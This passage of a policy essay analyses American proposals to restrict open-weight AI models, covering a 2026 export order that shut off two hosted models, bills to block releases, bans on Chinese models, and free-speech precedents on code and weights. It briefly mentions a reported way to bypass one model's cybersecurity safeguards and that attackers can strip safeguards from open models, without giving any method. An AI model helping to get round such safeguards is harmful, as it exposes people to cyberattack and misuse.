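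The British ban on nudification tools offers a better test. It began on a known date in one country, four weeks after Wang and colleagues' data end. Researchers could compare British visits to nudification sites with visits from similar countries without a ban. They would also need to measure VPN use, as Danaher and colleagues did for piracy, because visitors who hid their location with a VPN would make the ban look more effective than it was. The Home Office did not publish its guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until October, so a comparison limited to the first few months would mostly measure how suppliers and users responded to the threat of prosecution.

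## What could restrictions on open-weight models achieve?

Britain's ban on nudification tools covers programs made for one harmful purpose. Most uses of a general open-weight model are lawful, so American proposals mostly try to block particular releases, keep out Chinese models or limit who may use them. None of these proposals had taken effect by early December 2026, apart from some rules on what the government may buy. Their likely effects depend on whom they would bind, and earlier bans give some idea of how those people would respond.

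### How the government shut off two hosted models

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide, which shows how completely a government can stop the use of a private model. Fortune reports that the order barred even foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. American export law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Khawam asks whether using a hosted model is an export, though Anthropic obeyed the order.

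The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. According to Anthropic, officials worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

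The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion is when a product reaches people the controls are meant to exclude. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement that it would begin restoring access the next day.

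The order cut use to zero because customers had never had a copy of either model. A similar order about OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b would not have stopped anyone who had already downloaded it. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, but neither the government nor the developer can remotely turn off a downloaded model.

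The June order was also easy to undo. Officials can restore a hosted model they wrongly shut down, or later allow an open release they wrongly delayed, but they cannot take back an open release they wrongly allowed. This is a good reason to examine the most capable open models before publication, although a long delay can still ruin a small developer.

### The export rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department made the first American attempt to control model weights directly. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion mostly limited exports of AI chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department exempted all published weights because it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted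 private models less capable than the best open one.

The rule therefore applied to companies that kept their weights secret, and not to weights that anyone could download. It was meant to keep the most advanced private models away from hostile governments, which depended on developers and foreign data centres guarding the files well. It could not have reduced the use of open models, and it might have encouraged open release, because a company could need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for the whole world. PGP's supporters had used a similar gap in the encryption controls when they exported source code as a printed book.

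The exemption for weaker private models would also have narrowed the rule over time, because more private models would have become exempt with each better open model. This never happened because on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

### Keeping Chinese models out

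Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much broader ban in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His bill would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. People who broke the ban would face the penalties in existing export law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Congress has not passed the bill.

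The bill would apply to everyone in the United States, including a student who downloads a model at home. It would not affect copies that arrived before the ban took effect, since nobody has to import them again. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a copy that one American gives to another, or an American company's fine-tune of a Chinese model.

To stop home users, the government would have to monitor downloads or prosecute enough people to make the threat believable. Sweden's law against file-sharing probably lost its effect because so few cases reached court. Companies would comply with much less enforcement. Canadian marketers began to follow the country's anti-spam law before anyone had paid a major fine, and a fine is a far milder penalty than prison.

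Masnick describes how the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in July 2026. Sanctions and trade listings would have been quick ways to act against Chinese developers because neither needs a new law, but their effects differ.

A listing on the Commerce Department's Entity List limits supplies to a foreign company, but it does not forbid Americans from downloading what the company publishes. The department listed the Chinese developer Zhipu in January 2025. The listing may have made training more expensive, but seventeen months later the company, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, and American coding tools included its models.

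Treasury sanctions on a developer would forbid Americans to deal with it or its property. American hosts would probably drop its models at once, as websites and wallets dropped Tornado Cash. Sanctions might have less legal force against copies already in circulation, because an appeals court ruled that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property. That comparison is uncertain, because a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence gives up most of its control over them but could still own the copyright. Kimi K3 would be an easier target in one respect, because its licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions on Moonshot would forbid that agreement.

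Another obstacle is that the emergency-powers law behind most sanctions bars the president from using it to restrict imports or exports of "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as informational materials.

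A ban on Chinese models would also remove much of the choice that makes open models attractive. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) says that most of the capable open models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin wants the United States to make building its own safer open models a national priority. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which generally means legal protection for those who meet set conditions.

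Better American models would make a ban easier for businesses to accept, much as the iTunes store helped people give up file-sharing. But they would do little to prevent misuse unless they were also harder to alter, because an attacker who lost access to a Chinese model could remove the safeguards from an American one.

### Bills to block a release

Several proposals in Congress would instead let the government stop a dangerous model before publication. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they must design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain releases it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in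 federal court.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

If a law covers only the "most advanced" models, meaning the best at any given time, it might never apply to open models that trail the leaders by a few months, however dangerous they are. A law based on a fixed test of dangerous abilities would cover open models once they met its threshold, even if private models were more capable by then.

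In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are working on the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

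*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two other bills. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before release and even before the company used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards.
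- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, based on tests by independent organisations.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but it would set no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Conner (2026) describes the current arrangement in Lawfare as licensing in all but name. The administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covered. Anthropic has circulated its own bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) thinks this bill could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

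The power to block a release works only if the regulator finishes testing the model, with its safeguards off, before publication, because the power restricts the developer and has no effect on copies already published. An emergency order after publication could stop the developer from offering more copies, and American hosts too if the law covered them, but it could not remove copies from private machines.

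These bills also have to define which models they cover. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Some leading open models may fall below that line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 160 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025. Moonshot may have used far more for K3, and later stages of training add to the total. Still, a rule based only on computing power could miss a very capable model that was efficient to train.

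The threshold in the July version counts substantial modifications as well as the original training, so it might cover a company that heavily retrains a large model. But someone who removes a small model's safeguards would stay far below it.

Timing is another weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the act at the beginning of 2027, those measures would apply from mid-2028. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on home computers trail the leading models by a year or less, which implies that many of the abilities of today's leading models would be available at home by then. The law could still control later and more dangerous models.

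The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If courts applied this to copies of an open model that other people run, the risk of lawsuits could prevent many open releases without any official having to block one.

Restrictions are harder to enforce against foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes any company operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could cover Moonshot or Z.ai. But an American fine is little threat to a company with few American assets. The US government would have to threaten the company's access to American customers and hosts, or persuade the company's home government to enforce similar rules.

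### Federal contractors and sensitive infrastructure

In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommend the narrower step of keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A Senate bill introduced on 21 July would ban certain AI models across the federal government, according to AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026). It is separate from the House's SAFE AI Act, despite the shared abbreviation.

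Restrictions like these apply to agencies, contractors and the operators of systems such as power grids, but not to home users or most other businesses. Their reach depends on whether they also limit what contractors do outside their government work. A 2018 law forbids agencies to contract with companies that use certain equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, even if the companies use it only for other customers. A similar clause for AI models would affect a large part of American industry, because so many companies sell to the government.

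Contractors would also have to know which models they use. This is harder than checking for a Huawei router, because a coding tool may include a Chinese model that the customer never chose, and a fine-tune may have a new name. The city of Rio de Janeiro's model, for example, began as one of Alibaba's. Suppliers would have to disclose the origin of their models, and auditors would need a way to verify this.

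The ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software shows how a ban can work without removing existing copies. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred the Russian company from selling the software in the United States, and from updating existing copies after 29 September. People could legally keep using it, but antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates, so the department didn't need to make anyone delete it. An open-weight model doesn't depend on updates in this way, so a similar ban would take longer to work and would mostly affect businesses that want the newest models.

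A contractor rule could still achieve its purpose, which is to reduce the risks of hidden flaws in Chinese models and of important systems coming to depend on a Chinese supplier. Only the covered organisations have to comply for the rule to work, and they could lose contracts and licences if they don't. The rule would not prevent a criminal from using the same model to attack a power company, or protect the company from hidden flaws in models made elsewhere.

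### Possession and harmful use

Of these American proposals, Hawley's comes closest to punishing people for having a model. Britain's coming offence on child abuse image generators covers possession, but those generators have no legitimate users. A possession ban on K3 would make offenders of researchers and ordinary businesses unless they were exempted. Companies would delete their copies, and some home users would too, out of fear.

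The police would mostly discover the other copies while investigating something else. The offence would then give prosecutors another charge. It might also let the police act before a planned attack if they already had a suspect, but it wouldn't help them find one.

Laws against harmful use prohibit fraud, breaking into computers and making weapons, without restricting copies of the model. Their effect depends on how often the police catch offenders. Spam was lower after months with more trials, and paid denial-of-service ("booter") attacks fell for a few weeks after some court sentences, so some offenders respond to the threat of prosecution. But prosecution happens after the crime, which is too late for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

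### What courts decided about source code

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and publishing a file may count as speech. The main precedents concern source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its code in the 1990s, but the government required an export licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for him. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. It therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, and found that they gave officials too much discretion with too few safeguards. The ruling covered only source code, and the judges did not decide whether the machine-readable version of a program was also protected. It never became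 a lasting precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government relaxed the controls in January 2000, before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials told him that a printed book chapter containing code needed no export licence but an electronic version did. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges said that courts must also consider what the code can do, and that national security could justify some restrictions. They sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

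The third case was the appeal over DeCSS, the program for unlocking DVDs. Eric Corley, the publisher of the magazine *2600*, argued that the order to stop posting it violated the First Amendment. In November 2001 the appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld the order. It applied intermediate scrutiny because it found that the law targeted what DeCSS does to a DVD, not any idea the code expresses. Under that test, a law is valid if it serves an important public interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

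Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, had also rejected the argument that an order would be futile because DeCSS was already widely available. He reasoned that if courts accepted this argument, defendants could escape any order by encouraging enough other people to break the same law. A court can therefore restrain one publisher even when it cannot remove the other copies.

In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A judge may block publication of very dangerous technical information, but the order is hard to defend after someone else has published the same thing. An order against an open-weight model would face this problem as soon as another developer released an equivalent model.

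### Whether model weights are speech

It is harder to argue that weights are speech than that source code is, because people can't read weights. A developer writes the training code, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably does not protect weights as speech, since most people download them to use as a tool.

The argument for protecting model weights as expression is that a file can carry expression even if people don't read it directly. A digital film is also a long string of numbers that makes no sense without a program to play it. Researchers publish weights to share their results, and others study them to learn how models work. Developers also choose the training material and shape how the model answers, which arguably makes the model itself a form of expression.

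The comparison with film is only partly convincing, because a film file contains a particular work made for an audience, while a model can produce text its developer never imagined. The scientific use of weights is a better reason for protection, because it resembles what persuaded the judges in Bernstein's and Junger's cases. Even if courts accept that reason, Corley's case suggests that the government could still regulate what a model does, as long as the rule is not a disguised attempt to suppress ideas.

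The legal risk would therefore depend on the type of restriction. A rule about what the government buys, or what software runs a power grid, has little to do with publication. An order to hosts is more open to legal challenge, since hosts publish files for others. A requirement to get a licence before releasing weights is the most open to challenge because it is closest to the rules that Bernstein challenged. This is a problem for supporters of regulation, because only a power to act before release could keep a dangerous model from determined users.

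The free-speech safeguards that Vagle wants in any licensing system have a precedent in film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and, to enforce a ban, must go to court and prove that the film is not protected speech. The court hearing the case must also rule quickly.

The Senate draft meets part of this standard because developers could challenge a decision in federal court, but *Freedman* requires the censor to start the case. The administration's unpublished framework would be harder to defend, because developers cannot check whether officials are applying it fairly. A short deadline for decisions, though it would protect developers, could force testers to approve a model they don't understand, since they may need months to find out what it can do without its safeguards.

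To ban Chinese open-weight models, the government would have to show a danger other than data collection, such as hidden sabotage. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The court accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on TikTok's American users. That concern also applies to a chatbot hosted in China, but a downloaded model can run without sending anything to its developer. The government would also have to deal with *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 ruling that protected Americans' right to receive political publications from communist countries by post.

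### Which groups each restriction could affect

The entries below are rough judgements based on the record of earlier bans. They apply to a case where the United States acts alone and makes a reasonable effort to enforce its rules. "Before release" means a power to test models and block their publication.

| Restriction | Casual users | Businesses | Determined attackers | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
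| Before release | Never get a blocked model, but keep models already published | Same as casual users | Could be denied the model, unless someone leaks it or releases an equivalent | Little effect without their own government's help or pressure on their American sales |
| Hosting | Large fall in use, smaller if foreign hosts are easy to find | Large fall, except where they run their own copies | Some delay, more for models that need a data centre | Lose American distribution, but can publish elsewhere |
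| Business use | Affected only through products that include the model | Large fall among the companies covered | Almost none | Lose American customers |
| Possession | Some give up out of fear | Nearly all delete their copies | Little effect until police have a suspect | Little direct effect, fewer American users |
| Harmful use | Deters some offenders if prosecutions are frequent | Lawful use continues | Little effect before an attack, punishment afterwards if caught | Almost none, unless they take part in the crime |
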